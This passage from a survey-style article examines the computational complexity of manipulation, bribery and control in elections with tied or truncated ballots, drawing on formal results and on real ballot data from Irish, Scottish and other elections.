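The argument against allowing it is that the axis then loses the property for which theorists most value it. When all voters are single-peaked in the standard sense, or single-plateaued, some candidate loses no head-to-head contest. With outside options there may be no such candidate. Menon and Larson give an example with five voters and the axis a, b, c, d, e:

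- a > b > c > d ~ e
- b > c > a ~ d ~ e
- c > d > a ~ b ~ e
- d > e > a ~ b ~ c
- e > d > a ~ b ~ c

Candidate d beats a by three votes to one and b by three to two. Candidate b beats c by two to one, with two voters indifferent. Candidate c beats both d and e by three to two. Every candidate loses at least once, and b, c and d form a cycle.

The cycle disappears if the ties stand for missing information. The fourth and fifth voters have peaks to the right of c, so any single-peaked strict ranking consistent with their ballots puts c above b. With c above b on those ballots, c beats b by three to two and also defeats every other candidate. Fitzsimmons and Lackner reproduce a smaller example by Fishburn, in which one voter submits b > a > c, two submit c > b > a and two submit a > b ~ c. These ballots also produce a cycle, and the axis a, b, c allows the tie to be broken only as b > c.

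The same is true of the tied sincere ballots in the hard max-scoring Borda elections. On the axis a, p, b, a voter who submits a > p ~ b has only one possible single-peaked strict ranking, a > p > b. If election officials knew the axis and filled in every ballot that had only one single-peaked completion, these elections would become easy. The hardness depends on treating the tie as real indifference, and a voter who is indifferent between p and b does not always prefer the nearer of two candidates on the same side. Menon and Larson's results thus describe voters who care only about the candidates near them, while the 2016 results describe voters who always prefer the nearer of two candidates on the same side.

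Later work has not settled which version is better. Fitzsimmons and Lackner report that under the wider version, where ballots with ties are possibly single-peaked, several multi-winner rules that are hard to compute in general have fast algorithms, but manipulation generally does not become easier. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), which studies elections held over several rounds, adopts Lackner's version for truncated ballots. There seems to be no newer result on the manipulation problems themselves.

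### Where the preferred candidate stands

With strict, standard or single-plateaued ballots, manipulating a scoring rule is trivial if p is at the end of the axis, because only one ballot ranks p alone in first place. The problem does not always get harder as p moves towards the centre, even with strict rankings. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found a counterexample with five candidates and scores 4, 3, 2, 0, 0.

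If p is in the centre, with two rivals on each side, manipulation is easy. A voter whose favourite is to the left of p ranks every candidate on the right below p. If this voter puts p second, a rival on the left gains at most 1 point on p, and p gains at least 1 on each rival on the right. If p is third, both numbers are 2. The same holds for voters on the right, so p gains at least as much on one side as it loses to the other and never trails rivals on both sides at once. The coalition can rank p first, then the candidates on a side where no rival is ahead of p, then those on the other side.

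The balance fails on the axis a, p, b, c, d. A voter who submits b > c > d > p > a gives b 4 points more than p, but gives p no more points than a. The problem is NP-complete in this case. For the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, sincere voters submit a > p > b > c > d with weight 320 and b > c > d > p > a with weight 128. Each manipulator's weight is four times a number on the list, so the coalition's total weight is 128.

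The sincere ballots give a 1,280 points, b 1,152 and p 960. The coalition, which has total weight 128, raises p to 1,472, so a can gain at most 192 points and b at most 320 without passing p. The ballot p > a > b > c > d gives a 3 points and b 2, while p > b > c > d > a gives b 3 and a none. If more than 64 of the weight goes on the first ballot, a passes p, and if less than 64 does, b passes p. The coalition therefore has to split its weight equally between the two ballots.

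The result holds for standard and single-plateaued ties under all four schemes, with different sincere weights for min. Under min, this reverses the usual difference between the versions. With outside options, the problem is easy wherever p is on the axis, because the coalition can vote p > a ~ b ~ c ~ d and no other ballot is better for it. In the standard version, the problem is hard, and that ballot is not allowed because b, c and d are on the same side of p.

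## Bribery, control and completing other voters' ballots

The coalitions considered so far choose only their own ballots. Someone with money or administrative power may also be able to change how other people vote or who votes. In *bribery*, the input is an election, a preferred candidate p and a limit k, and the task is to decide whether changing at most k ballots can make p win. In *control by adding voters*, the input also includes a list of unregistered voters whose ballots are known, and an organiser, called the chair, may add up to k of them, as in a targeted registration drive. In *control by deleting voters*, the chair may remove up to k voters.

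Bribery combines deletion with manipulation, because the briber removes up to k ballots and writes new ones in their place. The chair in a control problem writes no ballots. As Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra observe, control can therefore never become easier when voters may cast more kinds of ballots. The strict elections that made the problem hard can still occur, all four schemes count them as before, and the chair has no new options in them. A briber gains options, because the new ballots may contain ties.

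### Adding voters under plurality

With strict rankings, control by adding voters under plurality can be solved in polynomial time. The chair adds as many voters who rank the preferred candidate p first as the limit allows, then checks whether p wins.

If voters may tie candidates for first place, the problem becomes NP-complete under max and average. The result for max comes from an older proof for approval voting, which is the same as plurality with max on bottom orders. For average, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets. Given 3k elements and a collection of triples, this NP-complete problem is to decide whether k of the triples contain every element exactly once. The reduction works as follows:

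1. The candidates are p and one rival for each element. The number k is a multiple of 4, which is always possible after adding a few new elements and triples.
2. The registered voters leave every rival slightly ahead. The rivals form groups of four, and for each group k + 3 voters tie its members for first place. One more voter ranks p first. Each rival has (k + 3)/4 points and p has 1.
3. For each triple, one unregistered voter ties p with the three rivals in it, as in p ~ b1 ~ b2 ~ b3 > …. Under average, this ballot gives each of the four a quarter of a point.
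4. If the chair adds k voters, p finishes with 1 + k/4 points. A rival can then gain only a quarter of a point without passing p, so no rival may appear on two added ballots. The k ballots name 3k rivals, so each rival appears exactly once.
5. Adding fewer voters fails. With k − 1 additions, p only draws level with rivals who gained nothing, and every added ballot helps three rivals.

When k = 4, there are 12 rivals with 1.75 points each. If the unregistered voters' triples are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, the chair can bring every candidate to exactly 2 points by leaving out {3, 4, 5}. If the chair leaves out {4, 5, 6}, rival 3 finishes with 2.25 points and beats p.

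Only ties for first place cause this difficulty. Plurality stays easy with truncated ballots, because each ranks a single candidate first. It also stays easy under min and round-down, where a ballot that ties p with other candidates for first place gives p no points.

The size of the tie also affects complexity. Reger (2016) reports in *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* that adding voters under k-approval with strict rankings is easy for k up to 3 and NP-complete from k = 4. Under 3-approval, a ballot that helps p also supports two rivals, so the chair is choosing pairs, a problem that fast matching algorithms solve. Under 4-approval, each useful ballot supports three rivals, and choosing triples is the exact-cover problem.

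### Bribery can become harder or easier

Unweighted plurality bribery is easy with strict rankings. The briber repeatedly picks a voter who ranks the current leader first and has that voter rank p first instead. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra note that an earlier proof for approval voting implies that the problem is NP-complete under max when voters may tie candidates for first place.

A small election illustrates the reason. Three voters submit a ~ b ~ c, c ~ d ~ e and d ~ e ~ f, with the other candidates below. Nine more voters each rank a single rival first. Two choose a, two choose b, two choose f, and one each chooses c, d and e. Each of the six rivals then has 3 points and p has none. If the briber may change two ballots, p can reach only 2 points, so every rival has to lose at least one point. Changing two ballots can do this only if each ballot supports three rivals and no rival appears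 on both. The briber must therefore bribe the voters who submitted a ~ b ~ c and d ~ e ~ f. In a larger election of this kind, finding the right ballots amounts to finding an exact cover.

The construction also works under average with two changes. Each ballot outside the triples ties its rival with two dummy candidates who appear on no other ballot, and every rival appears on seven ballots instead of three. Each rival then starts with 7/3 points, and two bribes bring p to 2.

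Weighted bribery under *t-approval* (k-approval, written with t because k is now the bribe limit) changes in the opposite direction. With a fixed number of candidates and strict rankings, it is NP-complete unless t is 1 or every candidate gets a point. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra chose these rules because manipulation is hard under them but deleting voters is easy. If deleting voters were hard, it would stay hard with ties, and bribery probably would too.

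Under min, the problem is in P. The algorithm uses the best ballot described earlier:

1. Every bribed voter submits p > (everyone else tied).
2. Among voters who submitted the same ballot, the briber changes the heaviest first.
3. The briber tries every way of dividing the k bribes among the possible ballots.

With three candidates, there are at most 646,646 ways to divide ten bribes among the 13 possible ballots. The briber cannot just choose the voters whose deletion would help most and then replace their ballots. For example, if a voter submits b > a ~ p and b already has no more points than p, deleting this ballot achieves little, but changing it to p > a ~ b gives p extra points.

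The same algorithm works under min for every scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates. Switching a voter to the best ballot never reduces p's lead over any rival, and switching a heavier voter raises that lead at least as much as switching a lighter one with the same original ballot. With strict rankings, weighted bribery is NP-complete for all these rules except plurality and the trivial rule.

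### Bribery when voters lie on an axis

Menon and Larson studied weighted bribery in elections with three candidates and single-peaked voters. With strict rankings, bribery is hard for the same scoring rules as manipulation, namely those that give second place some points, but less than half as many as first place.

When second place is worth at least half as many points as first place, all the bribed voters can submit the same ballot, as the manipulators can. The briber groups voters by which of the four possible ballots they originally cast, then tries every way of dividing the bribes among the groups, bribing the heaviest voters in each group first.

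In the hard cases, the reduction turns a coalition into ordinary voters whom the briber has to buy. These voters start with the ballots a > p > b or b > p > a, and the briber can buy only as many voters as there are in this group. The proof must show that buying anyone else is no better. Per unit of weight, buying one of these voters can improve p's lead over both rivals by at least s1 − s2, while buying any other voter improves a lead by at most 2s1 − s2. With scores 3, 1, 0, these amounts are 2 and 5. When s1 is more than twice s2, the second amount is less than three times the first, so it is enough for each of the intended voters to be at least three times as heavy as any other voter. Menon and Larson arrange this by splitting heavy sincere voters into several lighter ones.

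With truncated ballots, weighted bribery is NP-complete under average for every three-candidate scoring rule except plurality. Under round-down, veto is also an exception. The table includes the other two rules studied.

| Weighted bribery, three candidates, axis | Strict rankings | Truncated ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, average or round-down | P | NP-complete |
| Borda, min | P | P |
| Scores 3, 1, 0, average or round-down | NP-complete | NP-complete |
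| Scores 3, 1, 0, min | NP-complete | P |
| Eliminate(veto), p must win alone | P | NP-complete |
| Baldwin's rule | P | NP-complete |

The proof for eliminate(veto) adapts the manipulation result from the previous section, in which the coalition must divide its weight between p > a ~ b and a > b ~ p. The voters who replace the coalition initially vote b > a > p. Their weights are large enough that the briber can reach the required total only by bribing all of them.

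Bribery is easy under Baldwin's rule when ballots are strict and single-peaked, because the rule then elects the candidates who lose no head-to-head contest. Candidate p is one of them when voters with favourites to the left of p hold at most half of the total weight, and voters with favourites to the right also hold at most half. Only one side can exceed half, so the briber buys the heaviest voters on that side. With truncated ballots, every candidate can lose at least one contest, as in the five-voter example in the previous section, so this method no longer applies.

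### Paying voters to rank more candidates

Voters who rank only some of the candidates may be open to persuasion about the others. In *extension bribery*, a campaign manager with a fixed budget pays such voters to rank more candidates below those already on their ballots. Each voter's price depends only on how many candidates the voter adds. Baumeister, Faliszewski and colleagues (2012), who named the problem in *Campaigns for Lazy Voters*, consider such a campaign less invasive than ordinary bribery because it does not change the voters' stated preferences.

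If every price is zero, the problem is easy under min. The manager asks each voter who left out p to rank p next, which is the best move under every scoring rule and under maximin with supporter counts. With nonzero prices, the manager must also choose which ballots to pay for. This is a knapsack problem, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find a solution whose cost is within any chosen percentage of the minimum.

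Under max, adding a candidate to a ballot's ranking can only lower the scores of those still unranked, so if completing ballots is free, the manager's best strategy is to complete them all. Voters who have ranked only p then act exactly like manipulators, so the problem for Borda is NP-complete.

Extension bribery under Borda with max is NP-complete when each added candidate costs one unit, even if no voter has ranked more than six candidates. The proof reduces from exact cover. Each triple {b1, b2, b3} has a ballot p > b1 > b2 > b3 that leaves everyone else unranked. Each rival starts k − 1 points ahead of p, and the budget is k. Choosing a triple means adding a harmless candidate to its ballot, which takes a point from every rival outside the triple. After k additions, each rival has lost k points minus one for each chosen triple that contains it. Each rival must lose at least k − 1 points,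 so no rival can be in two chosen triples.

Menon and Larson studied extension bribery with weighted voters and showed that, with zero prices, it contains manipulation with truncated ballots as a special case. The sincere voters have complete ballots and the coalition members have blank ones, so choosing the extensions is the same as choosing the coalition's votes. The special case requires the sincere ballots to be strict, as they already are in Menon and Larson's earlier reductions. Weighted extension bribery with three candidates is therefore NP-complete for all the rules under which they had shown the coalition's problem to be hard, such as average Borda, STV and Copeland^α with α below 1.

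### A single manipulator and unfinished ballots

Menon and Larson also considered a single manipulator who sees only truncated ballots and does not know how the voters would rank the remaining candidates. They asked whether the manipulator can vote so that p wins for at least one way of completing the other ballots, and showed that this problem is NP-complete wherever they had proved the coalition's problem hard.

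Their proof adds a manipulator of weight 0 to an extension-bribery election. A similar argument works without weight-0 voters. It starts with any election that is hard for a coalition to manipulate, keeps one member as the manipulator, and treats the other members as voters with blank ballots. The manipulator can succeed for some extension of the blank ballots exactly when the coalition could have succeeded.

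For example, in the three-candidate average Borda election built from the list 1, 2, 9, the member of weight 18 is now the only manipulator, and the voters of weights 2 and 4 have ranked only p so far. Candidate p can be a co-winner only if the manipulator votes p > b > a and the other two voters extend their ballots to p > a > b.

The hardness comes from the ballots that other voters have yet to complete, since manipulation by a single voter is easy under every scoring rule when ballots count as submitted.

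Eliminate(veto) remains easy for a fixed number of candidates when p must win alone. The search through elimination orders described earlier still works if the truncated ballots are completed in the same reverse order.

A manipulator may instead have a probability distribution over each voter's ballot. Conitzer and colleagues defined the problem of deciding whether candidate p's probability of winning exceeds a given number r, and Menon and Larson extended their results to truncated ballots. If each coalition member picks uniformly at random from all possible ballots, p has a positive probability of winning exactly when the coalition can make p win. The problem is therefore hard even for r = 0 whenever coalition manipulation is hard.

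Computing a candidate's probability of winning can also be hard when manipulation is easy. In a three-candidate eliminate(veto) election, one voter of weight 1 submits p > a > b. For each number on a Partition list, another voter with that weight submits a > p > b or b > p > a with equal probability. If the weights split evenly, b has one more veto than a and goes out first, and p then beats a by one vote. If the split is uneven, the rival with more support survives the first round and beats p. With the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, two of the 32 equally likely outcomes are even splits, so p wins with probability 1/16. The list 3, 5, 6, 8, 14 has no even split, so p's probability of winning is zero.

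This kind of hardness offers limited protection, because a manipulator can roughly estimate p's chances by simulating the election many times. The hard part is distinguishing a tiny probability from zero.

### Possible winners

Konczak and Lang introduced the general form of this question in 2005. Each ballot is a partial order, which may leave any pair of candidates uncompared. A candidate is a *possible winner* if it wins under at least one way of completing the ballots to strict rankings, and a *necessary winner* if it wins under every way. Unweighted coalitional manipulation is the special case in which some ballots are complete and the rest are blank.

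*The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (Chakraborty and Kolaitis, 2020) summarises the results for pure scoring rules with unweighted voters and an unlimited number of candidates. A scoring rule is pure if its scores for m + 1 candidates come from inserting one value into its scores for m candidates. Finding necessary winners takes polynomial time for all pure scoring rules. Finding possible winners takes polynomial time for plurality and veto, and is NP-complete for all the others.

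The problem can become easier when the ballots are weak orders and each tie represents missing information. In a 2-approval election with two ballots p ~ a ~ b > c and one ballot a > b ~ c > p, p loses to a under all four schemes if the ties mean indifference. If the ties mean that the order is unknown, the ballots may stand for p > a > b > c, p > b > a > c and a > c > b > p. Then a and p have 2 points each, so p is a possible winner.

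*The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences* (Kenig, 2018) gives a fast algorithm for k-approval on such ballots. It places p at the top of its tied group on every ballot, which fixes p's score, and calculates how many points each rival would have to lose from its highest possible score. In the example, a and b could each reach 3 points while p has 2, so each must lose one. On each ballot, at most one tied group covers both places that earn a point and places that don't. A network-flow algorithm then determines which members of that group get no point. In the example, each ballot p ~ a ~ b > c leaves either a or b without a point, so a can lose its point on one ballot and b on another.

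Kenig's algorithm also works for the rule with scores 2, 1, …, 1, 0. For rules with at least four different score values, the problem remains NP-complete on weak orders.

Chakraborty and Kolaitis studied voters who rank only the candidates they know, such as viewers who rank the films they have seen. An unranked candidate could belong anywhere in such a voter's order, whereas on a truncated ballot it belongs below the ranked ones. Deciding whether these ballots can be completed so that a given candidate wins is NP-complete for every pure scoring rule except plurality and veto, even if each ballot leaves out at most two candidates.

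| What the ballots leave open | 2-approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on some ballots, nothing on the others | P | NP-complete |
| The order of the candidates tied for last | P | NP-complete |
| The order within each tied group | P | NP-complete |
| The places of candidates the voter doesn't know | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Any pairs of candidates | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Baumeister and colleagues proved the second result for 2-approval, and their algorithm also covers ballots that rank only some candidates at the top and bottom. *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020) notes that Borda remains hard on those ballots.

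### Manipulators with partial knowledge

*Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2016) defines three goals for manipulators who know only part of each of the other ballots. *Weak* manipulation makes p win in at least one completion of those ballots, and *strong* manipulation makes p win in all of them. *Opportunistic* manipulation makes p win in every completion where some choice of the manipulators' ballots would make p win. The table gives the paper's results for a single manipulator who submits a strict ballot, or an approval list under fallback.

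| Rule | Weak | Opportunistic | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, veto | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| k-approval (k ≥ 2), Bucklin, Borda, maximin | Hard | Hard | Easy |
| Fallback | Hard | Easy | Easy |
| Copeland^α | Hard (α ≠ ½) | Hard | Hard |

For k-approval, weak manipulation is NP-complete even if each ballot leaves the order of at most four pairs of candidates unspecified.

Opportunistic manipulation is easy under fallback because approving p alone works whenever any ballot would. Ties can have the same effect under other rules. Suppose two voters in a three-candidate Borda election submit p > a > b and b > a > p, and a third is known only to rank p last. If the third ballot is a > b > p, a manipulator with a strict ballot must vote p > b > a to make p a co-winner. If it is b > a > p, the manipulator must vote p > a > b. No strict ballot therefore works in both cases. Under min, p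 > a ~ b makes p a co-winner in both, so the manipulation is strong as well as opportunistic. Under average, the same ballot fails in both cases because it gives each rival half a point.

Under min, opportunistic manipulation is therefore easy for every scoring rule and any coalition size. Strong manipulation is also easy if the other voters' ballots will all be complete, because the coalition can submit its tied ballots and check whether p is a necessary winner.

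*Strategic voting with incomplete information* (2016) considers voters who know only the current front-runner, the candidates' scores or the results of the head-to-head contests.

Missing information can also make control harder. Reger studied control by a chair who must be sure that p wins in every completion of the ballots. Under k-approval, the complexity of adding voters does not change if only the registered voters' ballots are incomplete, but if the unregistered voters' ballots are incomplete, the problem can go from P to NP-complete for 2-approval and 3-approval.

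Under 2-approval, suppose an unregistered voter is known to rank p first, then b1, b2 and b3 in an unknown order, with everyone else below. Any of the three could get the voter's other point, so to be safe the chair has to count a point for all three, just as under approval voting for the ballot p ~ b1 ~ b2 ~ b3. Choosing which voters to add is then the exact-cover problem again. With truncated ballots, the problem stays in P. If a voter has ranked only p, any rival might get the other point, so adding the voter does not safely improve p's lead over anyone, and the chair can ignore such voters.

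## What real ballots and experiments show

Voters usually stop ranking early when the rules allow it. In one Irish general election, 43,941 voters in Dublin North chose among 12 candidates. Narodytska and Walsh report that the median voter ranked 4 of them, the mean was 4.98, and only 8.3 percent of voters ranked all 12. In Dublin West, where 29,988 voters chose among nine candidates, the median was also 4, and 12.7 percent ranked everyone. A ballot that leaves out only one candidate has no tie, so the share of ballots without ties may have been a little higher than the share that ranked everyone.

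Narodytska and Walsh date both counts to 1992, but *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2026) dates PrefLib's Irish ballots to the 2002 general election. It lists a 12-candidate election with 43,942 votes, almost certainly the Dublin North count, so 2002 is probably the right year.

### Ties in recent elections

Some voters truncate by choice and others because the ballot has too few places. Minneapolis lets voters rank up to three candidates and New York City up to five. To test how much such limits matter, Dickerson, Martin and McCune (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*, collected 1,171 elections in which voters could rank every candidate, including 1,066 Scottish local contests. They then cut every ballot to a fixed length and recounted each election by single-winner STV. The winner stayed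 the same in 76.1 percent of elections with one ranking per ballot, 89.7 percent with two and 96.8 percent with three.

The recount assumes that voters would list the same favourites if they could rank only a limited number of candidates. A Minneapolis voter whose three favourites have no chance may rank three stronger candidates instead, and a recount cannot detect this.

Ties above last place are much rarer, mainly because most elections forbid them. Delemazure and Peters found that 899 of the 206,117 ballots (0.4 percent) in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election could be read as rankings with at least one tie. In Scotland's 2017 local elections, officials rejected 1.6 percent of ballots for having several first choices. Some of these voters probably made a mistake, and others may have wanted to tie candidates, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would use ties if the rules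 allowed them. But in a close 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, treating such ballots differently would have changed the winner.

Forbidding ties altogether can also lead to more invalid ballots. In the 1983 Australian Senate election, voters in New South Wales had to rank 62 candidates strictly, and 11.1 percent of ballots were invalid. After a 1984 reform let voters submit truncated rankings or rank parties, the invalid share fell to 3.5 percent.

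Data on voters who can tie candidates anywhere in their rankings come mostly from surveys and trials of approval voting, and researchers often exclude these data from their studies. For example, *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) excludes 19 PrefLib elections based on the American National Election Studies because they contain too many ties.

### Short ballots as a tactic

Members of the French Academy reportedly truncated their Borda ballots. This helps a voter's favourite if unlisted candidates get no points and the first candidate still gets the full score. With ten candidates, listing only the favourite puts it 9 points ahead of every rival, whereas a complete ballot puts it ahead by 5 points on average.

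The Irish Green Party's round-down version removes this advantage, because the short ballot then gives its candidate only 1 point more than each rival. But it also gives voters a reason to fill in the whole ballot even if they know nothing about most of the candidates, and a strategic voter can fill it with candidates who have no chance of winning.

Narodytska and Walsh report that voters in Tasmanian parliamentary elections must rank at least two candidates if three are standing, and at least three if four or more are. They describe the rule as a defence against certain kinds of strategic voting.

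Under Borda with min, such a rule would make weighted manipulation NP-complete again for three or four candidates, as it is with strict rankings. A ballot that meets the minimum then leaves out at most one candidate, so it contains no ties. The rule would do much less with ten candidates, because a manipulator could rank the favourite first and two hopeless candidates next, and still give the favourite 9 points more than every serious rival.

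Narodytska and Walsh proved that under STV, truncation never helps a coalition elect its candidate to a single seat. Tasmania uses STV, but its elections fill several seats, which the proof does not cover, so truncation may have some strategic use there.

### The PrefLib experiment

The only experiment on manipulation with truncated ballots seems to be in Narodytska and Walsh's 2014 paper. They used PrefLib data from Irish elections, the Debian software project, the Electoral Reform Society, Glasgow City Council, Formula 1 and skiing results, and a survey of sushi preferences. They took one or more elections from each dataset and sampled 32 or 64 votes at random, 100 times for each size. They then searched for the smallest coalition that could make a given candidate win under Borda, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per search.

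The manipulators all had to rank the same number of candidates, which was 3, 6 or 9 in elections with up to 20 candidates and 15, 30 or 45 in elections with 54 or more. Narodytska and Walsh also tested complete ballots. The table gives the average coalition size for samples of 32 votes, with the average search time in brackets and the columns labelled as in the paper.

| Election and printed label | Shortest ballots | Middle length | Longest truncated | Complete |
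|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 and skiing, 54 candidates, min | 34.0 (11.8 s) | 16.7 (7.2 s) | 11.2 (7.4 s) | 9.3 (8.1 s) |
| Same, round-down | 18.3 (6.5 s) | 18.3 (8.3 s) | 16.2 (11.1 s) | 17.5 (15.7 s) |
| Sushi, 100 candidates, min | 5.1 (4.7 s) | 2.7 (4.4 s) | 1.9 (4.8 s) | 1.0 (8.3 s) |
| Same, round-down | 10.8 (7.6 s) | 10.8 (10.1 s) | 10.8 (14.1 s) | 10.8 (62.1 s) |
| Irish election, 12 candidates, min | 16.6 (1.5 s) | 6.9 (1.0 s) | 4.5 (1.1 s) | 3.4 (18.4 s) |
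| Same, round-down | 9.6 (1.1 s) | 9.5 (1.9 s) | 7.9 (6.9 s) | 7.5 (10.2 s) |

The figures labelled min conflict with the paper's proof that ranking only p, the manipulators' preferred candidate, is the best ballot under that scheme. By the same reasoning, leaving the lowest-ranked candidates off a ballot with p first never reduces p's lead over anyone, so longer ballots cannot reduce the number of manipulators needed. Yet the table shows that number falling from 34.0 to 9.3 in the Formula 1 and skiing election as ballots get longer.

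Round-down would produce this pattern because it gives p as many points as there are candidates on the ballot, so the coalition size should be inversely proportional to ballot length. In the Formula 1 and skiing election, coalition size times ballot length is nearly constant, at 510 (34.0 × 15), 501 (16.7 × 30) and 504 (11.2 × 45).

The sushi figures labelled round-down are impossible under that scheme. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) describe ballots on which each person ranked 10 of 100 kinds of sushi. Under round-down, 32 such ballots give any kind at most 320 points. If eight manipulators submit complete ballots with p first, four ranking the rivals in one order and four in the reverse order, they give p 792 points and each rival 392, so no rival finishes with more than 712. Eight manipulators are therefore always enough, but the average in the table is 10.8.

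The two sets of columns are therefore almost certainly swapped, but a swap does not explain every figure. In an eight-candidate Debian election with 64 votes, the average under the round-down label falls from 20.7 manipulators with the shortest ballots to 10.6 with complete ones, a drop that Min does not allow either. The averages cover only the elections solved within the time limit, so searches that needed larger coalitions may have timed out more often when ballots were longer. Narodytska and Walsh do not report how many searches timed out.

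With the labels corrected, search times under min rise with ballot length in all three elections in the table, as expected, because longer ballots give the manipulators more rivals to place. The experiment did not include the best ballot, which ranks only p and requires no search. Under round-down, manipulation is NP-complete even for two unweighted voters, but no average search time in the paper exceeds 43 seconds. The samples were small, with 32 or 64 votes, and the averages leave out the hardest cases.

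### The worst-case objection

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, so a fast algorithm may still solve the manipulation problem in almost every real election. Narodytska and Walsh acknowledge this and call their hardness results only a first step towards understanding the effect of truncated ballots.

For strict rankings, there is considerable evidence that the manipulation problem is easy to solve in typical elections. Walsh describes a theorem by Procaccia and Rosenschein that covers most scoring rules and many ways of generating random votes. With n voters, a coalition much smaller than √n can almost never change the result, and a coalition much larger than √n almost always can. When voters decide independently, the gaps between candidates' scores are typically of the order of √n. In an electorate of 10,000, it is uncertain whether a coalition can change the result only when it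 has around 100 voters. Xia and Conitzer proved a similar result for a large class of rules that includes STV.

Algorithms for finding manipulations also do well in practice. Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein gave a greedy method for unweighted Borda that needs at most one more manipulator than the minimum. Walsh computed manipulations of STV by a single voter in reasonable time even with hundreds of candidates, although the problem is NP-complete.

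Walsh also looked for hard elections under weighted veto. According to the *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024), one experiment used three candidates, 36 to 196 sincere voters and up to 50 manipulators, with 10,000 random elections for each data point. Hard cases occurred when votes were highly correlated and the election was evenly balanced, or "hung". Adding one voter whose preferences were independent of the others made these cases easy.

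The veto election built from the list 3, 5, 6, 8, 14 in the first section illustrates why. Sincere voters of weight 35 submit a > b > p, and the manipulators, with weights 6, 10, 12, 16 and 28, fail because they cannot divide their vetoes equally between a and b. If one sincere voter of weight 2 who submits p > a > b is added, the manipulators with weights 10, 12 and 16 can veto a while the other two veto b. Candidate p then wins with 74 points against 71 for a and 73 for b. With the extra voter, an approximately equal split is enough.

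Procaccia and Rosenschein suggest in reply that their theorem may direct attention to other distributions of votes, under which manipulation could be hard on average. Real voters' preferences are correlated, as they were in Walsh's hardest elections. But Walsh also sampled correlated votes and real elections, and the manipulation problem was easy to solve in most of them.

The objection also weakens the hardness results for tied ballots, because the reductions for average scoring and Copeland depend on exact differences. It does not affect the results showing that manipulation is easy. The best ballot under min works in every election, so no distribution of votes makes manipulation under min hard.

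### How often real elections can be manipulated

Manipulations that are easy to find may still be rare. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) measured how often some group of voters could elect a candidate they all prefer to the sincere winner. The data come from 162 real elections collected by FairVote, an American organisation that promotes ranked voting, and from 2,243 sets of film ratings by Netflix users. Durand made several randomly altered copies of each election and set of ratings.

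Durand compares the results with a model in which each voter adopts one common ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Every rule has a critical value of θ. In large electorates, manipulation is almost always possible below this value and almost never possible above it, so a low value means the rule resists manipulation well. The table gives these critical values for five candidates, along with the complexity results for strict rankings.

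| Rule | Critical θ, five candidates | Two unweighted manipulators, any number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| STV | 0 | NP-complete |
| Maximin | 0.14 | NP-complete |
| Baldwin | 0.20 | NP-complete |
| Plurality | 0.23 | P |
| Copeland, α = ½ | 0.25 | Open |
| Borda | 0.50 | NP-complete |
| Veto | 1 | P |

The model predicted the order of most rules by manipulability in both datasets, although the FairVote elections were much less manipulable overall. On the Netflix data, STV was manipulable in less than 12 percent of cases for every number of candidates from 3 to 11, while veto was manipulable in almost all cases with five or more. Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to these rates. For example, manipulating Borda is NP-complete, but Borda is more vulnerable than plurality, which is computationally easy to manipulate.

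Durand's rates do not measure the effect of ties. The FairVote ballots are mostly truncated, and Durand completed them at random. Netflix users often gave films equal ratings, but random noise broke those ties. The manipulators could submit only strict rankings.

For Borda, random completion comes close to average scoring, one of the four schemes for scoring ties. In a five-candidate election, a voter who ranks only one candidate leaves 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the others. Average scoring gives each of them 1.5 points, and random completion does so on average. With thousands of voters, the random differences from 1.5 largely cancel out.

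Letting the manipulators use ties would also change little under average scoring. In a Borda election, two manipulators who both submit p > a ~ b ~ c ~ d can instead submit p > a > b > c > d and p > d > c > b > a, and each candidate gets the same total as before. Any pair of identical Borda ballots with ties can be replaced in this way, so a large unweighted coalition gains almost nothing from using ties.

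Under min the rates could be quite different. With five candidates, a ballot that ranks p first and ties the rest gains p 4 points on every rival, while a strict ballot gains an average of 2.5. But sincere voters who truncate also give their favourites a larger lead, which can make the winner harder to overtake. Showing which effect is stronger would take a new measurement. No study published between 2023 and 2026 seems to have measured how often, or how quickly, voters can manipulate elections with tied ballots.

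Such a study could use better methods than random completion. *Proportionality in Practice* (2025) completes truncated Scottish ballots one candidate at a time, based on the choices of voters who ranked the same candidates first and then continued. Its results on proportional representation barely changed after completion. Ties above last place are harder to study because real data are scarce. Delemazure and Peters had to start from strict rankings in their experiments on equal first ranks, and one of their methods tied each pair of neighbouring candidates with a fixed probability.
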